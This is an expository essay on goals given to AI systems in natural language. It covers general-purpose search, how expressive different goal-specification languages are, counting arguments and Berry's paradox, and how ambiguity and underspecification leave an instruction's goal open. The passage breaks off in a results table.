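# Natural-language goals: expressiveness, determinacy and who decides what an instruction means

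## Natural-language goals and the claim of maximal generality

A natural-language goal is a goal that a person gives to a computer system in ordinary sentences. For most of the history of computing, people gave machines goals by choosing an item from a menu, filling in a form, or writing a formula in a language that engineers had designed for the purpose. These are all goal interfaces, channels through which a user gives a system its goal, and each accepts only the kinds of goal that its designer provided for. With systems built on large language models, a user can instead type "find a flat near the new office that allows a dog" or "get this program to compile", and the system will start working on either.

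A system that accepts goals in natural language may seem as general as a goal-taking system can be, because a person can type in any goal they can state. The argument has only a few premises, and most of them look safe. Judging it requires a definition of generality and some understanding of how the system turns a sentence into a plan.

### General-purpose search

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal specification from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. His first example was Benito, whose work over the previous couple of years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice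 and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People can plan for goals like these without having met them before, and whatever lets them do so is a general-purpose search.

Wentworth's simplest mechanical example is route-finding. The algorithm A* finds a path through a network of roads between any two points. If the destination changes from Seattle to Portland, the same algorithm finds the new route. This property is called retargetability, meaning that the same process pursues a different goal when it receives a different goal specification. He pointed out that a search may need this property even if its user only ever wants to reach Seattle. To get there from Los Angeles, it can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, which are smaller route-finding problems that the same method can solve.

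Wentworth required only that a general-purpose search handle a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment, so generality in this sense comes in degrees. The search need not solve every problem, or even every problem that someone can state briefly. Solving all the briefly stated ones would be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

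Some readers found the definition too loose. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that it seems to cover fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix, which he would not call search because the procedure never compares proposals. The looseness matters little here, since the question is which goals a search can be given.

A different worry is that a retargeted search may perform poorly. Wentworth's earlier *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposed that researchers find the search process inside a trained AI and write a new target into it. One commenter replied that the chess engine Stockfish depends on shortcuts for judging whether a move will help it win, and that these shortcuts would be useless for another goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth held that good shortcuts depend much more on the environment than on the goal. On a road map, for example, straight-line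 distance is a helpful guide for almost any journey. Both are probably right about their own examples. A search can accept a new goal and still pursue it badly, so counting the goals it accepts doesn't measure how well it pursues them.

### Three ways to specify a goal

A goal specification has to connect the goal's label to a test that separates success from failure. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact code for the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it.

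On a map, the user supplies two points, and a plan succeeds if the route begins at one and ends at the other. This leaves hardly any room for misunderstanding, but the user can't ask for a pretty road unless the designer has added a setting for it.

A logical formula gives the user more freedom. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation in automated planning, a goal is a set of conditions that must hold after the plan has run. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for household agents in simulation, gives the example of a meal with the conditions `cooked(chicken)`, `ontop(chicken, plate)` and `ontop(plate, table)`. A program can check each condition against the final state of the kitchen, and the user can combine conditions into goals that nobody listed in advance. But the conditions must use a fixed vocabulary. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural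 Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) includes a list of English goals for testing a shooting game whose formal model covers weapons, ammunition and health. "Eliminate bot b1" can be translated into that model, but "hide under a staircase" and "jump ten times" cannot, even though any player would know what to do.

In English, the kitchen goal might be "cook food". This doesn't specify chicken or a plate, and no program can check whether a kitchen satisfies it until something supplies the conditions. In the survey's terms, the user has provided *z* and left the system to provide *R*. Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that formal goal languages are precise but unintuitive and limited in what they can express, while natural language is easier and richer but introduces ambiguity and imprecision.

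### From sentence to goal to plan

Systems that take goals as sentences are built around a language model, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls "a machine for continuing text". The model takes in the text in its context window, the amount it can process at one time, and produces what comes next. An agent runs the model in a loop. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. The software around the model is called the harness, though usage of the term still varies. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says that the harness controls, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it may call and when it may stop. The user's sentence rarely reaches the model by itself. The harness may surround it with standing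 instructions, descriptions of tools, files and earlier messages.

One can describe what such a system does in two steps. First an interpretation function *i* maps the instruction and its context to a goal:

*i*(instruction, context) = goal

Then a search *s* maps the goal and the situation to a plan:

*s*(goal, situation) = plan

An early formalism similar to the interpretation function appears in *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), where a learned model *f*(*x*; *η*, *w*) uses its weights *η* to turn a description *w* into a function from inputs to outputs. The description alone does not determine the function, because a model with different weights could turn the same words into a different one.

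Engineers can separate interpreting a goal from planning how to achieve it. *Embodied Agent Interface* has a "goal interpretation" module that turns a sentence into symbolic conditions before planning starts, so a person can check how the system interpreted the sentence. More often, there are no such conditions to inspect. According to *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the standard approach for robots combines interpretation, planning and execution in one call to a model that takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements.

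Whether a trained model nonetheless contains something like the two parts depends on its internal structure. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that for search in general, the target has to be an input, because nobody could change a target that was built into the process. In A*, that input is a location. The essay says nobody knows what form the target takes in a search that a neural network has learned. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher commenting on Wentworth's earlier proposal, doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. He added that if they did, some other part of the system would have to decide how to retarget it from moment to moment. In a system that takes its goals as sentences, that part would interpret the sentences.

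The most detailed evidence comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, prompts that listed two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and had it write code for each in turn. They found 122 attention heads (components through which a model draws on earlier text) whose outputs encode the next job before the model has written any of it. A readout of those outputs, taken at the indentation of a new line, described the next job correctly about nine times in ten. When they transplanted this encoding into a program in another language, the model usually wrote the same operation in that language's syntax. So the model contains something that works like a goal, and its location is at least roughly known.

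However, a transformer, the usual design for language models, has too few layers to pass one internal state along a long stretch of text, so the model does not form this goal once and carry it forward. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps returning to the task description, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains. To test this, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description partway through the list of jobs, and the model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time. When they instead transplanted the model's apparent record of its own progress, it produced the predicted job only about 57% of the time, against 3% with random heads. The mechanism is therefore only partly understood, and the main results concern one model doing jobs that the prompt spelled out. They are still evidence against the view that the model finishes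 interpreting an instruction before it starts planning. If the account is right, the model works out the goal repeatedly, each time from a longer context.

Different ways of setting a task also don't seem to produce a single common representation inside a model. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) extracted internal task representations from a model given written instructions and from a model given worked examples of the same tasks. The two kinds of representation drew on different, partly overlapping components.

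The two-step model is therefore best read as a description of behaviour. After a system acts on an instruction, we can ask which goal would explain what it did, and then how well it pursued that goal. An outside observer cannot always tell. In 2024 Bansal and colleagues asked two assistants for recent papers that cited a particular paper. Microsoft's Copilot returned links to the paper itself, which suggests that it pursued the wrong goal. ChatGPT returned two citing papers out of a few hundred, which could mean that it pursued the wrong goal or that it pursued the right one with a poor search. The researchers counted both as misunderstandings, though ChatGPT's answer alone does not show that it misunderstood the request.

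### The argument for maximal generality

The idea that language is the natural interface for a general system predates today's agents. In the paper that introduced the language model GPT-2, Radford and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a system for a single task need only estimate *p*(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system may have to treat the same input differently for different tasks, so it should estimate *p*(output | input, task). They noted that language offers a flexible way to specify the task in the same string of symbols as the input and output. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) applies the idea to video games. It describes agents that follow free-form instructions, with the aim of doing "anything a human can do in any simulated 3D environment", and calls the approach "language-driven generality".

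Neither paper claims that no interface could be more general. But the stronger claim is easy to reach from there:

1. A search is more general the more goals it can take.
2. Natural language can state any goal that a person can state.
3. The system accepts any sentence.
4. So no goal interface could make the system more general.

The first premise follows the spirit of Wentworth's definition, though a system can take a goal without pursuing it well. The second is close to true by definition, at least if "state" means "put into words", but it leaves open how the goals that English can state compare with those of a formal language. The third holds in a weak sense, because a language model will produce some continuation of almost any text, whereas a PDDL planner rejects a formula with a missing bracket.

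The step from the third premise to the conclusion is doubtful. The first premise is about the goals that the search receives, while the third is about the sentences that the system accepts. The argument therefore needs an unstated premise, that when the system accepts a sentence, its search receives the goal that the sentence states. This holds for the map, where the algorithm uses the same points that the user enters, but a sentence has to go through the interpretation function first. A program that accepted every English sentence and always planned a drive to Seattle would satisfy the third premise, even though its search only ever received one goal.

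No real assistant is that bad, and how many different goals users can set by choosing their words has to be measured. The missing premise also assumes that a sentence states only one goal, which is far from obvious for "cook food". Bansal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to plan a business trip and gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent mistakes the trip for a holiday and books scenic flights and a luxury resort far from the meetings. It accepted the sentence without difficulty, and the sentence even stated the purpose of the trip, but the agent searched for a way to meet a different goal.

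## Expressiveness: which goals a language can state

The second premise of the argument for maximal generality is that natural language can state any goal a person can state. This is a claim about expressiveness, the range of goals a language can state. One language is at least as expressive as another if it can state every goal the other can. Sometimes neither language is more expressive, because each can state a goal that the other can't. The result of a comparison also depends on when we count two specifications as stating the same goal.

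### Comparing goal languages

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective for a program that learns by trial and error. Their comparison rests on policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. A formalism expresses an objective, in their sense, if it can produce the right ranking of all policies, ties included. If Ord(*X*, *E*) is the set of rankings that formalism *X* can produce in environment *E*, then *X* is at least as expressive as *Y* when

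Ord(*Y*, *E*) ⊆ Ord(*X*, *E*) for every environment *E*.

How a formalism ranks all policies matters, not only whether it picks out the right best one. Training often fails to find the best policy, and the ranking of the others then affects what the program learns.

The most common formalism is the Markov reward function, which gives each step a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A policy's score is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Subramani and colleagues, adapting earlier work, prove that no Markov reward function can express a certain simple goal. In a concrete version, a robot walks back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and lights a red or a blue lamp each time it arrives. It is equally likely to start in either room. Its owner wants the two rooms to have different colours and doesn't mind which room gets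 which.

If the robot always does the same thing in the same room, it has four possible policies. The owner likes red–blue (red in the kitchen, blue in the hall) and blue–red equally, and prefers both to red–red and blue–blue. At any step the robot is equally likely to be in either room, so a policy's score is proportional to the sum of two rewards. For red–blue it is

*r*(kitchen, red) + *r*(hall, blue).

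Red–blue must score higher than red–red. The kitchen term is the same for both, so *r*(hall, blue) must be greater than *r*(hall, red). Blue–red must also score higher than blue–blue, so by the same reasoning *r*(hall, red) must be greater than *r*(hall, blue). No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions.

Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on what happens over time, can express this goal. (Engineers also translate English instructions into it.) With ○ for "at the next step", the formula is

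(red → ○ blue) ∧ (blue → ○ red).

It is true exactly when the robot changes colour from one room to the next. A reward function with a small memory, which the paper calls a reward machine, can express the same goal by rewarding any colour that differs from the last one. A designer could also keep the Markov reward function and add the last colour to the robot's state, though that changes the environment rather than the language.

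Temporal logic also can't express some goals. Suppose a lamp's owner prefers red light to blue and blue to green. A formula is either true or false of a history, so if chance plays no part, it can separate good policies from bad ones but can't rank three policies. A Markov reward function can do this by assigning rewards of 1 to red, 0 to blue and −1 to green.

Many of the 17 formalisms are incomparable in this way. Five of them, including temporal logic and reward machines, can each express an objective that none of the other four can. The one formalism that expresses every objective does so by definition, because it takes the whole ranking of policies as its input. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general, though they did not directly study the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation.

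It is also debatable whether all this expressive power is worth having. Someone might want at least an even chance of catching a train and not care about improving the odds beyond that. A formalism that assigns a value to each complete history and maximises the expected value can't express this goal, because a better chance of catching the train always raises the expected value. If the number of possible histories is finite and a ranking of policies depends only on how likely each policy makes each history, then any ranking the formalism can't express breaks one of the standard axioms of rational choice. A strict decision theorist could therefore call the train goal unreasonable, but people often state such goals and listeners understand them.

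English can state every goal in these examples in a sentence. It can also state anything a formal language can, as long as somebody can explain that language in English. For example, a user can write out the rules of temporal logic, add a formula and ask the system to make the formula true. This supports the second premise, at least against rival languages that people can write down.

Some of the 17 formalisms are not languages of that sort. One allows any function that assigns a number to each infinite history, and most such functions have no finite description. Subramani and colleagues prove that a simpler-looking formalism is equally expressive, but the proof encodes a complete history in a single number. They acknowledge that a computer, which stores numbers with finite precision, could not rely on this encoding.

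### Whether people can say whatever they mean

The second premise becomes more interesting if it covers any goal a person can have in mind, not only goals they can put into words. The philosopher John Searle defended a principle of this kind in his book *Speech Acts*. He took it to be an analytic truth that "whatever can be meant can be said," as Wilson quotes him in a review of the book. Searle allowed that an existing language might be inadequate, but held that its speakers could then add new terms. Wilson objects that the principle is surely false if meaning exists separately from language, as pain exists separately from a cry.

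Searle allows for new terms to be added to a language, which makes the principle easier to defend but less useful here, because a user has to write instructions in English as it is now. *Can we say what we mean?* (2009) also challenges the principle by arguing that people understand sentences against a background of shared abilities and practices. A speaker may rely on that background without being able to put it into the sentence.

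Jerrold Katz's effability thesis holds that any language can express any proposition. On this view, speakers whose language lacks a word can coin one and define it with words they already have. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024) concedes that nobody can prove the thesis, but says that a single counterexample would refute it and that nobody has produced one. The lack of a counterexample is decent evidence that any human language can express whatever another can, but weak evidence that language can express every proposition, because nobody could state an inexpressible proposition without expressing it.

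We can easily make a thought expressible by stipulating a sentence for it. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, imagines that Alice is thinking about one fact and no other. We can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact, and language can then express it. He adds that this might not work for every fact, because there could be one that people can only think about together with two others, with no way to single it out and name it.

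The same trick works for goals. "Do what I have in mind" is an English sentence, and it arguably states whatever goal its speaker has in mind. If that counts, a single English sentence can state any goal a person can think of. But the sentence doesn't help a listener who doesn't already know the goal. Expressiveness in this sense is therefore easy to achieve, and a language can have it without giving a system any usable information about the goal.

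Some philosophers hold that no sentence fully encodes a proposition, or complete thought, even after we have settled its ambiguous words and worked out what "here" and "she" refer to. *You can say what you think* calls this the Ineffability thesis. For example, a request for a flat near the new office leaves open whether to rent or buy, how near is near enough and whether the user will walk or drive. The user can add these details, but they will leave further details open.

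*You can say what you think* rejects the assumption that thoughts are propositions and argues that people can generally express their thoughts. For goals, this reply is partly convincing. The user probably has no exact distance in mind, so a sentence that leaves the distance open may state that part of the goal completely. But they almost certainly know whether they want to rent or buy. On that point the goal is more definite than the sentence, so anyone who acts on the sentence has to get the missing information elsewhere.

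### More goals than sentences

No language can state every goal, even if people can say whatever they mean. Any language with a finite alphabet has only countably many finite strings, so we can put them in a numbered list, for instance by length and then alphabetically. There are too many goals to fit in any numbered list.

The lamp robot is enough to prove it. Suppose the robot walks forever, so a history is an infinite sequence of reds and blues. (Subramani and colleagues also treat histories as infinite.) A goal divides these histories into successes and failures. Suppose also that each string in the language states at most one goal, and let *g*ₙ be the goal that the *n*th string states, if any. Let *h*ₙ be the history in which the robot lights red on its *n*th visit and blue on every other visit.

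We can now define a goal *D* under which each history *h*ₙ is a success exactly when it is not a success under *g*ₙ, and all other histories are failures. *D* differs from *g*₁ on *h*₁, from *g*₂ on *h*₂, and so on, so no string in the language states *D*. We could add a new string for *D*, but the same construction would then produce another goal that the language cannot state. The argument applies to both formal and natural languages.

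Even if this simple robot makes only 30 visits, most goals for it are too long for a person to type in practice. The robot has 2³⁰ possible histories, which is just over a billion. The number of goals is therefore finite, and any of them could in principle be stated by listing the histories that count as successes. But there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ goals and far fewer short strings, so more than half of the goals need a description at least a billion bits long.

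Context complicates the count, because "do that again" means one thing after the robot has lit a lamp and another after it has watered the plants, whereas the formula for the two rooms always means the same thing. For English we should therefore count pairs of sentences and contexts. In principle this could defeat the argument. If a carpenter holds up a stick and says "cut it exactly this long", the goal depends on the length of the stick, so one sentence can state a continuum of goals.

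A computer can't exploit this, because its context also arrives in finite form, as text or as the pixels of an image. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so it can receive only finitely many inputs at one time. If it maps each input to a single goal, it can receive only finitely many goals, though the number may be enormous.

The goals that English cannot state probably don't matter much to users. Most of them follow no pattern that would allow a short description, and it is hard to see how anyone could come to want such a goal. The counting argument refutes the claim that English can state every goal, but not the weaker second premise, which covers only goals that a person can state.

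### Berry's paradox and the largest number

The description of *D* above is in English, which leads to a contradiction if the language is also English and "the goal that the *n*th string states" has an exact meaning. The description is then one of the strings on the list, say the *k*th, so the goal it states is *g*ₖ. But it states *D*, which differs from *g*ₖ by construction. Most likely, the description does not state a definite goal when applied to English.

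Berry's paradox, which Bertrand Russell attributed to an Oxford librarian, is a shorter puzzle of the same kind. It concerns the phrase "the least number that cannot be described in less than twenty syllables". Only finitely many phrases have fewer than twenty syllables, so some numbers cannot be described by any of them, and one of those numbers must be the smallest. But the quoted phrase seems to describe that number in 18 syllables.

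In January 2007 the philosophers Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga competed to write down the largest finite number (MIT, *Large Number Duel*, 2007). According to Futility Closet's *The Outer Limits* (2016), the rules banned basic vocabulary about meaning, so neither man could write "the smallest number bigger than any number named by a human so far". They also agreed not to build on each other's entries.

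*The (big) numbers game* (Golfouse, 2024) describes a big-number contest that began with 1, a row of 1s and a row of factorials, and later reached the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number that any program of a given size can produce before it stops. Rayo won with the smallest number greater than every finite number that can be named in the language of set theory with a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols or fewer. He borrowed the idea from Berry's paradox but avoided the contradiction because his entry was in English, and so was not one of the set-theory names it referred to.

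In *Naming the largest number*, Simmons (2018) explains why a number-naming contest needs a separate language. An earlier proposal would have let any reasonable modern mathematician judge the entries. Simmons replies that whether an entry names a number may depend on which mathematician you ask. He therefore considers contests in a "precise language", which has exact rules for both grammar and meaning. Philosophers still dispute whether set theory qualifies.

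The logician Alfred Tarski proved that even a precise language can't express its own notions of truth and reference if every sentence in it is either true or false. Set theory therefore can't define which of its own expressions name numbers, so Rayo had to define this from outside the theory. Simmons describes languages that can express their own notion of truth, but not every sentence in them is either true or false.

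English lets people talk about the meanings of English sentences, and as a result some of those sentences have no definite meaning. Expressiveness does reduce precision here, but this problem arises only when a language describes itself, so it doesn't explain why "cook food" fails to specify a dish.

Roy Cook, who teaches logic, misstated the contest's winning entry in a 2017 post for Oxford University Press, *Really big numbers*. He gave it as the least number that set theory can't describe in a googol symbols. Readers pointed out that he had left out the words "bigger than". Many numbers smaller than Rayo's have no description that short, and the least of them is tiny compared with Rayo's. Cook's sentence was precise, but it stated a goal he didn't mean. He agreed with the readers and left the post as it was, as a lesson in how a small slip in wording can make a massive difference to the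 mathematics.

### Sentences accepted, goals stated and goals achievable

A system that accepts any sentence will accept some that state no goal and others that state a goal nobody can achieve.

The request "Print the smallest whole number that nobody can ask for in under a hundred letters" states no goal that a system could satisfy or fail to satisfy. The request has only 68 letters, so any number it picked out would be one that somebody had just asked for in under a hundred letters, which contradicts the description. A language model will still accept the request and may well print a number.

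"Find a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem" is different. It states a goal, and an unusually exact one. The system has to find positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and a whole number *n* greater than 2, such that

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ.

A short program can check any proposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians looked for one for centuries without knowing whether any existed, until Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that none do. The proof showed that the goal can't be achieved, but the instruction "find a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem" still states the same goal as it did before.

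A goal can also be achievable even if no sentence states it. If the lamp robot takes its goals in a precise language, no string in that language states *D*. Suppose the 500th string on the list asks for blue on every visit. The history with red on the 500th visit and blue on all the others fails that string's goal, so it is a success under *D*. The robot can therefore achieve *D* by producing that history, even though nobody can use the language to ask for *D*.

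## Determinacy: how far an instruction fixes a goal

Even when a language can express a user's goal, the sentence the user types may also fit other goals. Determinacy is the degree to which an instruction, in its context, fixes one goal. An instruction's admissible readings are the goals that a competent speaker could take it to state in that context. An instruction with only one admissible reading is fully determinate.

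### Agreement, repetition and unforeseen cases

Saying that an instruction fixes a goal may mean that competent readers agree on what the goal is. Smith and Lieberman (2013), in *Generating and Interpreting Referring Expressions as Belief State Planning and Plan Recognition*, asked 108 self-described native English speakers to interpret an ordinary-looking phrase, "the second biggest green circle", in a picture of three circles. The biggest circle was not green, so the phrase could mean either the second biggest of the green circles or the second biggest of all the circles, which was also green. The speakers favoured one circle over the other by odds of only 3 to 2.

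An engineer may instead mean that a system gives the same reading every time. This is easier to test but shows less. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming exercise that asks for a function to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it (such as "bca" for "abc"), occurs inside the first. The exercise doesn't mention an empty second word. The researchers generated many formal specifications of the exercise in each of two languages, and those within each language largely agreed. But the usual specification in one language required True for an empty second word, while the usual one in the other required False. Someone who had looked at only one language could easily have concluded that the exercise determined the answer.

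An empty string is not really a word, which supports answering False, but mathematicians normally count the empty string as part of every string, which favours True.

Beyond agreement or repetition, a user may want the instruction to settle each case before it comes up. Readers of the exercise could agree about every ordinary pair of words without ever having thought about an empty one. If somebody then asks them about it and they all answer True, their answers don't show whether the exercise required True all along or they all made the same sensible decision on the spot. Lawyers have long had a similar dispute over whether a rule already settles its borderline cases or leaves them to a judge.

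### How an instruction leaves a goal open

The most familiar cause of an indeterminate instruction is a word with more than one meaning. Smith and Lieberman imagine a clerk who sells five models of the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader. A customer who asks for "the big one" probably wants the largest device, but could want the one with the most storage.

An instruction's grammar can be ambiguous even if every word is clear. In "Paint the chair in the garage", the phrase "in the garage" can modify "chair", identifying which chair to paint, or "paint", specifying where to paint it.

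Words such as "every" and "a" cause a less obvious problem, because either can take the wider scope. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give the example "Every agent can prevent a breach". Let *A*(*x*) mean that *x* is an agent, *B*(*y*) that *y* is a breach, and *P*(*x*, *y*) that *x* can prevent *y*. The sentence then has two readings:

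∀*x* (*A*(*x*) → ∃*y* (*B*(*y*) ∧ *P*(*x*, *y*)))

∃*y* (*B*(*y*) ∧ ∀*x* (*A*(*x*) → *P*(*x*, *y*)))

In the first formula, each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one. In the second, every agent can prevent the same breach. Suppose one guard can stop a break-in at the front gate and another can stop an intrusion into the network, but neither can do the other's job. The first formula is true of this team and the second is false. If the second is true of a team, so is the first, so a designer who isn't sure which one the client meant can build for the second. Aruta and colleagues included a formula for each reading in their dataset when both readings of such a sentence were admissible.

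"Delete the old one" is grammatically simple, but in a folder with two old drafts it doesn't identify a file. The same words are determinate if the user is pointing at one of the drafts. Formal notation can have this problem too. In another of Aruta and colleagues' examples, a drone can make sure that "it will return to base sooner or later, and the rover can too". The English leaves some doubt about whether the rover can ensure its own return or the drone's. Their formula has only one grammatical structure, but it uses the condition `at_base` for both vehicles, so it leaves the same doubt until somebody defines `at_base`.

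Vagueness, unlike ambiguity, is a problem of borderline cases. Another of the clerk's customers asks for "the inexpensive ones". Smith and Lieberman assume that the customer has a cut-off price in mind, which allows four answers, from the two cheapest Kindles to all five. This assumption makes the readings easy to list, but the customer may never have thought of a cut-off. If so, a clerk who picks one adds to the request, and asking "what did you mean?" may not help.

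Sometimes the speaker relies on the listener to work out what a word like "everything" covers. "Put everything in the box" might cover the toys on the floor or everything in the room that will fit. It doesn't cover the house, and it can't cover the box itself, though the speaker states neither exception.

The instruction may also leave out a constraint. "Free up space on this disk" doesn't mention keeping the family photographs, but no competent speaker would take it as a request to delete them. It is harder to know whether the user still wants last year's downloads.

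An instruction is underspecified when something the intended goal requires is ambiguous or missing. Some researchers use "underspecified" more narrowly, for terms that are general rather than ambiguous, such as "bird", which covers both robins and owls. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that language models process ambiguous and general terms differently. The researchers trained models on text containing artificial words of both kinds. Inside the models, the meanings of the ambiguous words became distinct, while the general terms stayed general.

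### Compliance conditions and Ross's paradox

We can tell two readings of a statement apart by what would make each of them true. A command is neither true nor false, so to know which goal it sets, we need its compliance conditions, which separate the actions that comply from those that don't. Whether the command is binding is a different question. In an example from Vranas (2011), *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, you obey "Surrender!" if you surrender, and the command is binding on you if you have a reason to surrender.

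One way to define what counts as complying with an instruction is to match the instruction with a statement. "Post the letter" would match "the letter is posted", and a person would comply by making that statement true. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen used this idea to explain how one command can follow from another. Their method turns a command into the matching statement, draws a conclusion by ordinary logic and turns the conclusion back into a command.

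The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross showed in 1941 that this method gives a strange result. If the letter is posted, then it is posted or burnt. So the command "post the letter" yields the command "post the letter or burn it", and a person could comply with the second by burning the letter. Hansen points out in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that any behaviour will satisfy infinitely many commands that follow in this way from a single original. In *Directives and Norms* (1968), Ross still held that a duty to post a letter does not imply a duty to post it or burn it.

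The logician Georg Henrik von Wright first called this result "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical". Hansen explains how it can be harmless. If "you ought to post the letter" means that posting it is necessary for meeting all the demands on you, then posting or burning it is also necessary, because anyone who posts the letter has posted or burned it. But a planner's goal has to determine which outcomes are sufficient. If a planner's whole goal is "post or burn", a burnt letter counts as success, so the derived command can't replace the original.

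The philosopher Kit Fine avoids the result with a stricter notion of compliance, which he set out in two papers titled *Compliance and Command* (2018). An action exactly complies with a command if every part of it is relevant to carrying out the command. Posting the letter exactly complies with "post the letter". Posting it while whistling does not, although it includes an action that does. On Fine's account, one command follows from another only if two conditions hold:

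1. Every action that exactly complies with the original includes one that exactly complies with the new command.
2. Every action that exactly complies with the new command is part of one that exactly complies with the original.

"Post the letter or burn it" meets the first condition, because posting is one way to comply with it. It fails the second, because burning a letter is not part of any way of posting it. "Post the letter and lock the door" yields "lock the door", as it should.

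Commands joined by "and" still cause problems. Elgin, in *Compliance and Conjunction*, offers counterexamples to Fine's account of them. Ross's example is "At the signal, put on the parachute and bail out", which is not equivalent to two separate commands because the sequence matters. Hansen discusses a similar case from Ota Weinberger, in which somebody ought to leave the window closed and play the piano. It doesn't seem to follow that they ought to play the piano, since playing it with the window open might be forbidden. A system that achieves only half of such a goal may do worse than one that does nothing.

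### An instruction with four readings

Suppose a foreman tells a maintenance worker, "Inspect the valve and the pump or the tank before noon." This could mean inspecting the valve and either the pump or the tank, or it could mean inspecting either the tank alone or both the valve and the pump. The deadline could apply to every inspection or only to the tank, so the instruction has four possible readings.

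In the formulas below, *V*, *P* and *T* mean that the worker inspects the valve, the pump and the tank, respectively, at some time that day. *V*ₙ, *P*ₙ and *T*ₙ mean that the worker does so before noon. The probabilities are invented for the example.

| Reading | What the worker must do | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The valve, and either the pump or the tank, all before noon | *V*ₙ ∧ (*P*ₙ ∨ *T*ₙ) | 1/2 |
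| 2 | The valve at any time, and either the pump at any time or the tank before noon | *V* ∧ (*P* ∨ *T*ₙ) | 1/4 |
| 3 | Either the valve and the pump, or the tank, all before noon | (*V*ₙ ∧ *P*ₙ) ∨ *T*ₙ | 1/8 |
| 4 | Either the valve and the pump at any time, or the tank before noon | (*V* ∧ *P*) ∨ *T*ₙ | 1/8 |

Researchers sometimes have a language model supply such a list. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) includes a prompt for up to five precise reformulations of a question, with the instruction that different interpretations should lead to meaningfully different answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) includes a prompt for the likelihood of each interpretation, with the likelihoods adding up to 1.

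Entropy measures how much uncertainty the probabilities leave. Each reading contributes its probability *p* times log₂(1/*p*):

*H* = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Four equally likely readings would give 2 bits, and a single certain reading would give 0. In the worker's case, the figure of 1.75 bits is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right reading, if the worker asks the foreman about one reading at a time, starting with the most likely.

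The worker may not need to ask at all, as a comparison of some possible plans shows.

| Plan | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three before noon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Valve and pump before noon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Valve and pump in the afternoon | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3/8 |
| Tank alone before noon | No | No | Yes | Yes | 1/4 |
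| Valve before noon, tank in the afternoon | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Inspecting all three before noon satisfies every reading if "or" allows both alternatives. Ross thought people often use "either–or" to exclude doing both, and a foreman who meant it that way would object to inspecting all three. Inspecting only the valve and the pump before noon complies under either meaning of "or" and takes less work. The worker still has 1.75 bits of uncertainty about what the foreman meant, but that uncertainty doesn't affect whether the work complies.

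Indeterminacy matters when the readings call for different plans or take different amounts of time or resources. If each inspection takes an hour, the valve and the pump take two hours, while the tank alone takes one. There is a 1/4 chance that the tank alone would be enough, so finding out would save the worker 15 minutes on average. Asking is worthwhile only if getting the answer takes less time than that. The worker should ask about the grouping, which accounts for about 0.81 bits of the uncertainty, rather than the deadline. If the instruction arrives at one o'clock, the deadline matters instead, because inspecting the valve and the pump complies if "before noon" applies only to the tank, but no plan complies if it applies to everything.

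Entropy is therefore a poor guide, taken alone, to whether a system should ask a question. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested a rule of this kind with the model GPT-5.4 on general questions, database queries and requests for charts. The rule estimated entropy from eight guesses at what the user meant, and the model asked for clarification when the estimate exceeded 0.5. The researchers counted a conversation as clean if the model made no incorrect assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. The rule hardly changed the share of clean conversations:

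| Task | No guidance | Entropy rule | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 31.8% | 29.6% | 39.5% |
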